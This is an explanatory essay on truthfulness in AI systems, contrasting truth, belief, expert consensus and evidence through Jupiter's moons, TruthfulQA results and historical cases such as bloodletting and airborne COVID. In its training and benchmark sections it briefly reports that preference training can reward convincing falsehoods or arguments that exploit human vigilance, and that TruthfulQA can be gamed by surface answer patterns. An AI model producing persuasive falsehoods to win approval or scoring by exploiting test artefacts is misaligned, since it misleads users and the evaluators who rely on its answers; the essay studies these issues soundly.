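# Truthfulness in AI systems when consensus, belief and evidence disagree

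## Truth, belief, evidence and agreement

A truthful AI system states only, or almost only, what is true. The subject has grown with language models, AI systems that learn to predict text and usually receive further training to answer questions, because people now ask them about nearly everything. Their answers are hard to check because nobody has a list of the truths to compare them with. Developers and evaluators can instead check whether some group, such as the public or the relevant experts, agrees with an answer, whether the system itself believes it, or whether the evidence available at the time (observations, records, proofs and testimony) supports it. Agreement, belief and evidence usually point to the same answer, but they are different things and can conflict.

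### Jupiter's moons in 1800

Suppose an astronomer in 1800 says, "Jupiter has exactly four moons," and sincerely believes it. Other experts agree. In his dictionary entry *Jupiter*, the English mathematician Charles Hutton (1796) gave the planet "4 moons" with no more hedging than he gave its diameter. The agreement lasted for decades. In an 1858 edition of *Cosmos*, the naturalist Alexander von Humboldt still described Jupiter as the only outer planet for which nobody had found another moon in nearly two and a half centuries.

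The evidence was also good. Astronomers had timed the eclipses of Jupiter's four known moons closely enough to work out that sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth, and they used the same eclipses to find longitude. So people had spent a great deal of time looking near Jupiter, and at least one report of extra moons there had proved false when checked. Hutton (1796), in the entry *Satellites*, tells of a Capuchin friar in Cologne who thought in December 1642 that he had found five more. Gassendi, who had observed Jupiter on the same day, recognised them as five fixed stars in Aquarius already in Tycho Brahe's catalogue.

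The word "exactly" is the weakest part of the statement. William Herschel had found two moons of Uranus in 1787 and two new moons of Saturn in 1789, so anyone who followed the subject knew that a better telescope could reveal more moons. Hutton allowed for this by writing of four moons "now known" and leaving open whether time and better telescopes would show others. A long search had found no others by 1800, which supported "exactly four" well but could not rule out a moon too faint to see.

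Jupiter did have a fifth moon. In *Discovery and Observations of a Fifth Satellite to Jupiter*, Edward Emerson Barnard (1892) reported that on 9 September of that year, while searching around the planet with a 36-inch telescope in California, he noticed an exceedingly small point of light near the third moon. He doubted that anyone would see it with a telescope smaller than 26 inches, and thought even that size would need first-class conditions. He also argued that the moon was very old, because its orbit lies in the plane of Jupiter's equator and would have taken ages to settle there. If he was right, the moon was already orbiting Jupiter in 1800, and the astronomer's statement was false when the astronomer made it. "Exactly five" would also have been false, because Jupiter has 115 known moons, according to *The small moons of Jupiter*, a page that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) updated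 in October 2026.

Barnard's position on that first night was almost the reverse of the astronomer's in 1800. He was positive that he had found a new moon, but he got only one set of measurements before it vanished in Jupiter's glare, and he judged this "hardly proof enough for announcement". He confirmed the discovery the next night. Until then, "Jupiter has a fifth moon" was true, but only Barnard believed it, he thought his evidence was too thin, and every reference book would have contradicted him.

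| | "Jupiter has exactly four moons", 1800 | "Jupiter has a fifth moon", night of 9 September 1892 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: is it so? | No | Yes |
| Belief: does the speaker take it to be so? | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus: do astronomers agree on it? | Yes | No |
| Evidence: does what the speaker has to go on support it? | Yes, though "exactly" goes a little beyond it | Not yet well enough, in Barnard's judgement |

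The second night's measurements changed the evidence and, in time, the consensus. They left the number of moons where it was.

### The minimal sense of truth

We need very little theory to say that the statement of 1800 was false. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argue for holding AI systems to standards of truthfulness, and they use a deliberately minimal definition of truth, under which a statement "S" is true if and only if S. The standard example, that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, comes from the logician Alfred Tarski (1944). In *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, he wanted to do justice to Aristotle's remark that to speak truly is to say of what is that it is, and of what is not that it is not.

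The example is informative, though it looks empty, because its two sides are about different things. On the left, "snow is white" in quotation marks names a sentence, and the left side as a whole is a claim about that sentence. The right side uses the same words without quotation marks to talk about snow. Similarly, "Jupiter has exactly four moons" is true if and only if Jupiter has exactly four moons. The right side mentions only Jupiter and its moons, not astronomers' beliefs, telescope observations or a date.

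Tarski offered the pattern as a test for definitions of truth, not as a definition itself. Each instance, he wrote, partially defines truth, for one sentence only, and a general definition is adequate if every instance follows from it. He also showed that the pattern leads to a contradiction in a language that can describe its own sentences as true. Such a language allows the sentence "This sentence is not true", which, by the pattern, is true if and only if it is not true. Tarski therefore avoided such languages when defining truth. The paradox is important in logic but does not affect ordinary claims, such as those about moons.

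Philosophers disagree about whether there is more to truth than this pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997, substantially revised June 2026) describes the dispute. Deflationists say there is nothing more to truth than the instances of the pattern. Their opponents accept the instances but want an explanation of why they hold. Correspondence theorists explain them by agreement between statements and facts, and coherence theorists by how a statement fits with a set of beliefs. Others tie truth to evidence, as what inquirers would accept at the ideal limit of inquiry. Since nearly all of these philosophers accept the pattern, Evans and colleagues can use it without taking a side, and so can a developer checking whether a model's answer about Jupiter was right.

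The minimal sense gives the condition under which the astronomer's statement would be true, but no procedure for finding out whether it is, which in this case requires a large enough telescope. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) write that falsity is hard to determine, that the "truth status" of many claims has changed over time, and that researchers' notion of what is true is always provisional. In the minimal sense, the second claim needs rewording, because in 1892 astronomers changed the status they gave the statement, while its truth stayed the same. The other two claims stand. Anyone who marks an AI's answers as true or false is relying on what people currently accept, which may be wrong, as it was among astronomers in 1800.

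### Truthful, honest and undeluded

Evans and colleagues use this sense of truth to define three properties of an AI system. In the notation, "∀S" means "for every statement S" and the arrow means "implies".

- A system is **truthful** if everything it states is true: ∀S (states(S) ⇒ true(S)).
- A system is **honest** if it believes everything it states: ∀S (states(S) ⇒ believes(S)).
- A system is **undeluded** if everything it believes is true: ∀S (believes(S) ⇒ true(S)).

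These definitions are strict. Any system that says much will make some errors, so in practice "truthful" describes a system that rarely states falsehoods and especially avoids negligent ones. Negligent falsehoods are statements unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. "Undeluded" is relaxed in the same way. "Honest" is not, because a system could avoid ever contradicting its own beliefs even if some of them are wrong.

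The definition of "truthful" is also deliberately narrow. A system can meet it while misleading a user with carefully selected true statements. Evans and colleagues would like systems to avoid that too, and to be clear and well calibrated (about 70% of the claims that a calibrated speaker gives a 70% probability turn out to be true). They call all of this together "broad truthfulness", and set it aside because it is too vague for a precise standard.

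Honesty and freedom from delusion together guarantee truthfulness. Take any statement S that an honest, undeluded system makes. The system is honest, so it believes S. It is undeluded, so what it believes is true, and therefore S is true. Nothing in the argument depended on which statement S was, so it covers everything the system states:

states(S) ⇒ believes(S) ⇒ true(S)

The argument also works in reverse, as a way to sort failures. If a system states a falsehood, either it did not believe what it stated or it believed something false. The astronomer of 1800 was honest but mistaken on this one point. A swindler who sells a telescope with made-up specifications is dishonest but may have no false beliefs. Both give the listener a false statement, but the remedies differ, because better instruments would have helped the astronomer but would not stop the swindler from lying.

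A true statement can be dishonest. If a system believes Jupiter has exactly four moons and tells a user it has more in order to mislead them, the system is being dishonest, even though Jupiter does have more than four. Evans and colleagues nonetheless think a fully truthful system is almost certain to be honest, presumably because a system that regularly said things it disbelieved would need extraordinary luck for them all to be true.

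All this assumes that AI systems have beliefs, which is disputed. Jones and Bergen describe a controversy between researchers who think language models have the right causal connection to the world to hold beliefs about it, and others who think the models learn patterns in the form of language and lack the contact with meaning that belief requires. Evans and colleagues suggest attributing to a system the beliefs that predict its behaviour where it acts competently and correspond naturally to the computations behind that behaviour. But they prefer truthfulness to honesty as the standard, partly because an evaluator can test it without settling these questions about belief. Their second reason is that honesty, as defined, does not require truth. If training rewards a system for a false statement and penalises dishonesty, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood.

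A system that states nothing and believes nothing is truthful, honest and undeluded by these definitions, because it has no statements or beliefs that could violate them. (If it stayed silent but held false beliefs, it would still be truthful and honest, but deluded.) A silent system is useless, so Evans and colleagues conclude that developers have to raise both the chance that what a system states is true and the chance that it states a truth when asked. At the limit, the system would make a statement in answer to a suitable question if and only if the statement was true. Logicians similarly call a proof system sound if it proves only truths and complete if it proves all of them.

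### What training rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict human text, typically hundreds of billions of words or more. Software cuts the text into pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every position the model assigns a probability to each piece that might come next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that did come next. (The usual formulation minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next piece.) This rewards the model for predicting what people wrote. Much of what people write is true, and accurate information helps in predicting it, so the model acquires a great deal of accurate information. It acquires popular errors in the same way. Evans and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020, which would repeat the claim that breaking a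 mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

Further training then shapes the model's answers. In one method, people compare several answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the training rewards the first model for answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI used about forty contractors for this when it trained InstructGPT in 2022, and told them to favour truthful answers, among other things. Even so, the method rewards answers that seem true to the rater, so a convincing falsehood can score as well as a fact. Jones and Bergen warn that such training could produce arguments that work by exploiting weaknesses in people's vigilance. Another method uses questions whose answers a program can check, by comparing a mathematical result with an answer key, running code against tests, or putting a formal proof through a proof checker. These checks are a better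 guide to truth than a rater's approval, and for formal proofs they are a very good one. But in most cases they reward agreement with "ground truth", the evaluators' term for the answer they treat as correct, and that answer may be wrong. Many of the questions people ask language models also have no answer key.

If somebody had trained a model by all these methods in 1800, it would have learned from books that Jupiter has four moons. Astronomers rating its answers would have preferred "four", and any answer key would have listed the same number. Every method would have rewarded the model for answering "exactly four", which is wrong. "At least five" would have been right, but only as a lucky guess, and it is far from obvious that developers should have preferred a model that gave that answer. If nobody can consult the truth directly, what should people measure an AI's statements against?

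## Agreement among people as a stand-in for truth

It is easiest to check an AI's statements against what people already agree on, because accepted answers can be looked up. Most of these answers are right, but an AI held to them may also repeat accepted mistakes. A reader raised this concern with Evans and colleagues in an online discussion of *Truthful AI*, arguing that a sixteenth-century society using their methods would get an AI that told people to cure fevers with leeches. In the reader's example, regulators would enforce majority opinion in the belief that it was the truth.

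### The leech objection

Written out in steps, the objection has three premises and two conclusions:

1. A society means by "true" whatever most of its members believe.
2. People who train and check an AI for truthfulness can hold it only to what their society calls true.
3. In the sixteenth century, most people believed that leeches cure fevers.
4. So a sixteenth-century society using these methods would get an AI that prescribes leeches for fever.
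5. So the methods enforce majority opinion, whatever the regulators call it.

Premise 3 is roughly correct. Physicians bled feverish patients for centuries, sometimes with leeches. The wider public's opinion is harder to know, but patients tolerated the treatment.

Premise 1 is the weakest. A patient in 1550 could have said "Most people think leeches cure fevers, but it isn't true" without contradicting himself, and he would have been right. That would be impossible if "true" meant "believed by most people". The objection itself depends on the fact that leeches did not cure fevers, whatever people thought. If majority belief made things true, the AI's advice would have been true in 1550 and there would be nothing to object to.

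A weaker version of premise 1, that societies *treat* as true whatever most of their members believe, is also often wrong. Most people have no opinion about how many moons Jupiter has. They look it up in a reference book based on what astronomers say. On technical questions, the agreement that counts is usually among the relevant experts, who may be a tiny minority.

Premise 2 is much stronger, because evaluators mostly have to rely on what people already accept. But they can check some claims directly. Even in 1550, they could have counted how many fever patients recovered with bleeding and how many without. So conclusion 4 depends on what "these methods" include. The AI will prescribe leeches if the methods consist only of asking physicians and reading medical books, but it might not if they also include counting recoveries.

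Conclusion 5 does not follow even if the AI does prescribe leeches. A criminal court can punish only the people it finds guilty, and it sometimes convicts the innocent, but the law still forbids theft itself, rather than being convicted of it. An appeal court can therefore free someone when it comes to light that they didn't do it. Similarly, when new evidence goes against an accepted answer that most people still believe, evaluators have a reason to change it if they use agreement as a way of finding the truth, but not if they care only about agreement. This makes little difference, though, if they never look for new evidence.

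The rest of the objection is still serious. An AI will tend to repeat the mistakes of the people its developers rely on, unless something in the process corrects those mistakes.

### Where agreement gets in

Agreement first affects an AI system through its training text, because a model learns to give high probability to claims that many writers repeat. The agreement that counts is among everyone whose writing ended up in that text, weighted by how much they wrote and how often others copied it, rather than among the public or the experts.

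*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are likely given the text a model learned from. It contrasts these with ordinary failures of learning, such as GPT-3 answering 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. That mistake doesn't reflect a common belief among writers. A better-trained model should get the multiplication right, but it should also be better at imitating popular myths.

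Human ratings add the judgments of a second, much smaller group. The forty or so contractors who helped train InstructGPT often disagreed about which answer was best, and training on their preferences blends those differing judgments. If nearly all of them shared a mistake, their ratings would have done little to correct it.

Finally, agreement stands in for truth in the labels on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models. The labels reflect what the people who write the benchmark, and the sources they trust, agree on. Developers consider benchmark scores when they decide how to train a model, so the labels also influence later models.

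Web writers, raters and benchmark designers can disagree. Raters may reject a superstition that is common on the web, and benchmark designers may reject something that raters believe. "Majority opinion" is therefore a poor description of what a model learns, because it learns from several unrepresentative groups at once.

### Would a model have condemned Galileo?

Some writers think a language model's training text determines whether it sides with the consensus. *Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024), a paper on how human reasoning differs from AI, argues that a language model from Galileo's time could never have taken his side. A post on the Vatican Observatory's website quotes this argument with approval.

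Felin and Holweg imagine a language model trained in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, on everything published up to then. Nearly all the astronomy in its training text would put the Earth at the centre, including Aristotle, Ptolemy and the popular textbooks that summarised them. These works would far outnumber any by Copernicus. Felin and Holweg argue that a model's outputs depend on how often the training text mentions an idea, and that the model cannot run experiments to find out more. It would therefore describe Galileo's view as delusional and "in no way grounded in science". They add that the model would more readily endorse the astrology of Tycho Brahe, an eminent astronomer whose astrological writings were popular, because it could not distinguish beliefs that only seemed deluded from those that were.

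Most books in 1633 placed the Earth at the centre of the universe, but a model trained on them would not necessarily have said the same. Training rewards a model for predicting text, not for repeating the most common opinion. To continue a page of Copernicus well, a model has to write as a Copernican would. A model trained in 1633 would therefore have learned arguments from both sides. Its answer to a direct question would have depended on the wording and on any further training, though the more common view would have had a large advantage.

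The comparison is also lopsided because it sets a typical model against an exceptional person. The people who condemned Galileo were human too, and could have looked through a telescope. The Vatican Observatory post points out how closely the imagined model's verdict resembles the historical one, "foolish and absurd in philosophy". Galileo had an advantage over his judges partly because he had made new observations, including the phases of Venus and four moons of Jupiter. A model could not have made those observations, but it could have read his reports. The reports did not settle whether the Earth circles the Sun, since the phases of Venus also fitted Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. A careful reader in 1633 could reasonably have called the question open, but "delusional" was never a reasonable verdict.

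Felin and Holweg described the models of early 2024, and they acknowledge in a footnote that future systems might reason in ways they attribute only to people. A model that can search for new evidence, or that was trained on problems with checkable answers, can draw on more than the frequency of words. Researchers can also now approximate the thought experiment with vintage models, which are language models trained only on text from before a chosen date.

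### TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues built their benchmark to measure how often models repeat popular falsehoods. It is now mostly of historical interest, but remains a clear case of evaluators deliberately going against public opinion.

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception. The first 437 were selected by testing candidate questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right. The other 380 were written without being tested on the model.

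A claim counts as true on this benchmark if it describes "the literal truth about the real world". Claims that are true only within a belief system or tradition count as false, so a model that says Libras have friendly personalities is marked wrong even if it reports astrology correctly. A model that asserts nothing counts as truthful, as it does under Evans and colleagues' definition, so answering "No comment" every time would score 100% for truthfulness. The evaluators therefore also marked whether each answer was informative.

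The true answers came from Wikipedia or another listed source. For the false answers, Lin and colleagues also searched the internet for misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories. For example, one question asks where Walt Disney's body is. The accepted answers are that it was cremated or that it is in Glendale, California, and the false ones are that it was frozen or is buried under a theme park ride.

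Lin and colleagues' question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack shows that their labels rest on agreement among experts. The label is "no", and the source is a page from the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group. Lin and colleagues rejected a popular belief because medical experts reject it, without testing it themselves. This is sensible, but if the experts had shared an error, the label would have repeated it.

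The table shows results by model size. A larger model has more parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Parameters | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125 million | 43.6% | 10.3% |
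| GPT-Neo/J | 6 billion | 26.8% | 18.2% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 35.4% | 12.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| UnifiedQA | 60 million | 58.0% | 8.0% |
| UnifiedQA | 2.8 billion | 54.0% | 19.1% |
| GPT-3, told to avoid common myths | 175 billion | 58.1% | 21.4% |
| One person with internet access | – | 94% | 87% |

In every model family, the largest model gave fewer true answers than the smallest. When asked what would happen if a penny dropped from the Empire State Building hit you, the smallest GPT-3 answered that the penny would fall to the ground, and the largest answered that you would be killed. The small models did better partly because they gave vague or irrelevant answers, which are unlikely to be false. The share of answers that were both true and informative did not fall in the same way as model size increased.

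Lin and colleagues had good evidence that imitation was also a cause. They changed one to three words in each question to remove the misconception. For example, the largest GPT-3 had said that broomsticks can be used for flying, and the altered question asked about mops instead. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these altered questions. Selecting questions that GPT-3 got wrong had lowered its score, but the GPT-Neo/J models, which weren't used to select questions, showed a similar decline with size.

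The GPT-3 row with the special instruction is relevant to the imagined model of 1633. Lin and colleagues told the model to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. True answers rose from 20.4% to 58.1%, although the training text was the same. So how often a claim appears in that text does not determine what a model will say. But the share of true *and informative* answers rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. The instruction mostly got GPT-3 to stop repeating myths and seldom got it to state the truth instead. This gives Felin and Holweg some support for models of that period.

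Later models did much better. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reported in January 2025 that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones, even before the further training that shapes their answers.

Many researchers used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, but *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on it without seeing the questions. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of each other, so a test-taker could do well by picking the odd one out. According to *DISCO* (2025), which used the revised version, TruthfulQA's authors responded by giving each question one right and one wrong answer and removing outdated questions.

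That version has a weakness too. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length and number of negations. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, again without the questions. The main reason, according to the paper's project page, is that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. This is natural in a test about myths, where the right answer is often "no", but it means a model could score well by learning to sound like a debunker. Namjoo and colleagues released a cleaned set of 476 of the 790 question pairs.

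Other critics objected to the labels. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *HalluLens* that some answers marked correct were wrong, and that the benchmark was no longer informative because its questions were in models' training data. In *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) added new correct answers to 238 questions. Before that, a model that gave one of these answers could have been marked wrong.

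Lin and colleagues had expected some of this. They estimated from two outside checkers' answers that people would disagree with their marking on 2–6% of questions. One of those checkers was the person who scored 94%, and Lin and colleagues suspected that about a third of that person's "errors" were disagreements with the labels. The human score therefore partly measures agreement with those labels.

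### When agreement is good evidence

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is likely to be right. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of that is

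P = Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101−*k*), summed from *k* = 51 to 101, which is about 0.98.

Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. On average about 61 voters are right, and the number rarely falls to 50 or below. So the majority can be right 98% of the time even when each voter is only slightly more reliable than a coin flip.

If each voter has a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives the majority about a 2% chance, and adding voters lowers it further. We can't tell from the vote count alone whether voters are more likely to be right or wrong, because a 61 to 40 split looks the same in both cases. On many TruthfulQA questions, a member of the public may well have only a 40% chance of being right. On most everyday questions that chance is probably well above 50%, so people's agreement is usually useful evidence.

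Condorcet's result also depends heavily on independence. Suppose ten experts endorse a claim, and each would be three times as likely to endorse it if it were true as if it were false. If their opinions are independent, these 3 to 1 ratios multiply, and together the endorsements favour the claim by 3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1. If nine of the experts copied the tenth, the ten endorsements favour it by only 3 to 1. A claim that started out at 1,000 to 1 against would end up at about 59 to 1 in favour with independent endorsements, but at about 333 to 1 against with copied ones.

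Sixteenth-century physicians were much closer to the copying case, since they had learned medicine from the same ancient authors. But experts can lose their independence without copying anyone. Astronomers in 1800 could look at Jupiter for themselves, yet none of them saw its fifth moon, which is very faint and close to the planet's glare. A thousand more observers with similar telescopes would probably have missed it too, so their agreement would have added almost no evidence that Jupiter had only four moons.

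Asking several AI systems the same question is also a weaker check than it looks if they learned from similar text. On about a quarter of the TruthfulQA questions, the largest models from all four families gave false, informative answers. Independent errors would have produced this overlap on about 18% of the questions, based on multiplying the models' separate error rates. Some questions were harder than others, however, which would also produce a gap like this.

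In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that an agreement should be judged by what best explains it, rather than by how independent its members are. Scientists who criticise each other's work and divide up the labour become less independent, but their joint conclusion is often better as a result. A group may agree because it knows the answer, or because of luck, a shared bias, or some reason unrelated to the evidence. In 1956, for instance, leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject.

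Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold together:

- **The members share standards.** They use the same standards of evidence, the same formal methods and the same basic picture of what they are studying. Otherwise they may have agreed only on a form of words.
- **Varied lines of evidence seem to agree.** If a pattern shows up under several types of microscope, the instrument probably didn't create it.
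- **The group is socially diverse.** Suppose many different studies found passive smoking harmless, and it then emerged that tobacco companies had funded them all. The evidence would still look varied, but the funding would now be a better explanation of the agreement.

Agreement in a large and varied group is not enough without the evidence, because different biases can push in the same direction. Miller gives the example of medical scientists, who agreed from the mid-1950s until the 1980s that excess stomach acid causes ulcers. Three separate influences favoured this wrong answer: a prominent researcher had seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria were responsible, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and drug companies profited from long-term antacid treatment.

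A developer could use Miller's conditions to decide which agreements to use as labels in a benchmark. This takes more work than counting how many experts agree, because the developer has to check what their agreement is based on and who paid for the research. A consensus can meet the conditions to different degrees, and Miller claims only that the better it meets them, the more likely it is to be knowledge. The astronomers of 1800, for example, did fairly well on shared standards and less well on varied evidence, and they were wrong about Jupiter. Finding out how often such a consensus has been wrong requires looking at the historical record.

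## When the experts were wrong, and how often

Experts can agree on something false for two reasons. Sometimes the available evidence misleadingly favours the false answer, as it did for astronomers counting Jupiter's moons in 1800. At other times the evidence already favours the right answer, but most experts have not yet accepted it. Consensus and evidence disagree only in the second case. An AI that weighed the evidence perfectly would still repeat errors caused by misleading evidence, but it could avoid those that experts made only because they were slow to change their minds.

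To tell which mistake a group of experts made, we need to know what they accepted, what evidence they had, when that evidence changed, and when they changed their minds. Three well-known cases show how hard it can be to date those changes.

### Bloodletting

Leeches were most popular long after the sixteenth century. In the early 1800s the Paris physician François Broussais taught that all fevers came from inflamed organs, and he treated them by putting leeches on the skin above the organ. France imported 42 million leeches in 1833 alone, according to the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy*.

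Physicians' main evidence for bloodletting was that most of the patients they bled got better. Brabin (2021) reviewed nineteenth-century hospital reports in *The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia* and found that about four in five of the pneumonia patients who were bled survived. A doctor who bled everyone would have seen many patients recover, but could not have known how many would have recovered anyway. In the seventeenth century, the Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont had proposed treating some fever patients with bleeding and others without it, then comparing the deaths. There is no record that anyone did so.

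Pierre Louis, another Paris physician, published a more limited comparison in 1828 and expanded it into a book in 1835. He studied 77 pneumonia patients who had been healthy before they fell ill. All had been bled, so he compared the 41 who were first bled in the first four days of illness with the 36 who were first bled on days five to nine. The early group's illness was about three days shorter on average. But 18 of the early group died (44%), compared with 9 of the late group (25%), a result Louis called "startling and apparently absurd".

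These numbers are weaker evidence than their reputation suggests. Without an unbled group, Louis could not tell whether bleeding was better or worse than not bleeding. A patient who died on day three could only have been in the early group, which made early bleeding look more dangerous than it was. Louis also noticed that patients over fifty were more common among those bled on the first day. If timing had made no difference, a gap in outcomes this large would still have appeared by chance about 7% of the time. Louis concluded that bleeding had limited use but kept recommending it for severe inflammation of important organs. Critics nonetheless attacked his whole method, and a passage in *Medical and Physiological Commentaries* called his counting "immeasurably overrated".

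Better comparisons followed over the next few decades. Brabin pooled them and found that 527 of 2,648 bled patients died (19.9%), against 447 of 3,486 unbled patients (12.8%). But most of the unbled patients were treated later, when other parts of their care may have improved. One Edinburgh series of 648 patients also accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the death rate among bled patients falls to 15.3%. At one Stockholm hospital, which reported more than a thousand cases both before and after it gave up bleeding, the death rate fell only from 11.5% to 10.2%. By the mid-1850s this was reasonable evidence against heavy, routine bleeding, but it didn't prove that bleeding never helped. Nobody has ever run a randomised trial of bleeding in pneumonia patients.

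Medical opinion changed at about the same time. *Life and Writings of Botalli*, an American journal article of 1861, remarked that physicians now rarely used bleeding, though nearly all of them had used it a few years before. *The Open Body Closed* (Drakman, 2024), a study based on 8,807 annual reports by Swedish provincial doctors, dates the change in Sweden to the 1860s. One of these doctors condemned bleeding as a "despicable art" in 1860, two years after prescribing it himself. But William Osler's textbook still recommended moderate bleeding for pneumonia in 1892.

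Historians disagree about whether the evidence caused this change. Drakman found no discussion of bleeding's merits in the indexes of the main Swedish medical journals. She suggests that doctors had stopped thinking of the body as a system of flows that needed unblocking, and had come to see bleeding simply as a loss of blood. In Edinburgh, physicians argued about it openly. John Hughes Bennett said that bleeding had never worked, while William Alison thought pneumonia had changed, so that bleeding had once helped but now did harm. Most physicians in the debate sided with Alison, but historians have mostly sided with Bennett. *Change of type as an explanation for the decline of therapeutic bloodletting* argues that historians have given Alison too little attention.

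Before 1828, thin evidence misled physicians about bloodletting. After that, their opinion lagged behind the evidence by about thirty years counting from Louis's first paper, or perhaps ten counting from when good comparisons with unbled patients existed. If Drakman is right, the consensus improved partly for reasons largely unrelated to those comparisons.

### Continental drift

In 1912 most geologists thought the continents had always been roughly where they are now. That year the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that they had once been joined and had since drifted apart. He noted that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and that similar rocks and fossils occur on both sides of the Atlantic. One of the fossils is Mesosaurus, a small extinct reptile that could hardly have swum across an ocean. Wegener also pointed to traces of ancient ice sheets in places that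 are now hot, such as India.

Other geologists explained the fossils with land bridges that had since sunk. This was a poor explanation, because continental rock is lighter than the rock of the ocean floor and should not sink into it. But Wegener's theory had serious problems too. The physicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move a continent. Wegener also thought Greenland was moving away from Europe by metres a year, when the true figure is a few centimetres. The geologist Arthur Holmes proposed a better mechanism around 1930, in which slow currents of hot rock carry the continents along, but nobody could test it at the time.

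In the 1950s, new evidence came from the magnetism of rocks. When lava cools, iron minerals in it line up with the Earth's magnetic field, so geologists can use old rocks to work out where the magnetic pole was when the rocks formed. Rocks of different ages in Europe gave one path for the pole's movement, and those in North America gave another. The Earth has only one north magnetic pole, so the paths should have matched, and they roughly did if the two continents had once been side by side.

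In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews predicted that if new ocean floor forms at underwater ridges and spreads outwards, it should record each reversal of the Earth's magnetic field as a pair of stripes, one on each side of the ridge. A survey of a Pacific ridge, published in 1966, found almost perfectly symmetrical stripes. Within about two years, most earth scientists accepted that continents move.

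The historian Naomi Oreskes argues that the evidence for drift was already substantial in the 1920s. She says American geologists rejected the theory because it conflicted with their ideas about how to do geology, and not mainly because it lacked a mechanism, since they accepted ice ages without knowing what caused them. The historian Henry Frankel puts more weight on the scientific difficulties that each side could raise against the other, and thinks geologists changed their minds once one theory had overcome its difficulties. Opinion lagged the evidence by about forty years on Oreskes's account but by very little on Frankel's, which attributes the earlier error mostly to mixed evidence. Either way, geologists who dismissed drift outright in the 1920s were more confident than they should have been.

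### Airborne COVID-19

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on Twitter that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne", and called contrary claims misinformation. Infection-control specialists generally believed that the virus spread through contaminated surfaces and through large droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two. If so, washing hands and keeping a distance would give good protection. If people could also catch it from particles floating in the air, ventilation and close-fitting masks would matter much more.

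*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces the droplet view to Charles Chapin, an American health official who published an influential book in 1910. Chapin knew that people infect each other most easily at close range, and took this as a sign that large droplets were responsible. But floating particles are also most concentrated near the person breathing them out. Easy infection at close range is about as likely under either theory, so it is hardly evidence for either. Specialists went on making the same inference for a century. In one study of military barracks, researchers found that less crowding meant less illness, and concluded that droplets were to blame.

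Infectious disease specialists wanted very strong evidence before they would call a disease airborne. To show that tuberculosis was airborne, researchers piped air from a hospital ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years. About three a month became infected, compared with none in a group whose air had first passed under ultraviolet light. Specialists accepted the result, published in 1962, but most did not accept that measles and chickenpox were airborne until the 1980s. Health guidance also put the boundary between falling droplets and floating particles at 5 micrometres. The correct figure is roughly 100, which the engineer William Wells had published in 1934.

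In March 2020 the evidence about how the new virus spread was incomplete. An early report in *Nature* had said that airborne spread was possible but that other routes could not be ruled out, and there was no direct evidence that large droplets were the main route for *any* disease. It was reasonable to say "it may be airborne" but not to flatly deny it. The evidence for airborne spread became much stronger over the following year, with large indoor outbreaks, animal experiments, and infections in quarantine hotels between people who had never shared a room.

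WHO changed its position on airborne spread gradually. In July 2020 it called such spread possible but unlikely, in April 2021 it acknowledged that floating particles were important, and in December 2021 it clearly described airborne spread on a web page. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in *We coped, but only just* (2026), the announcement of its third report, that the initial British guidance was flawed because it did not account for how much the virus spread through the air.

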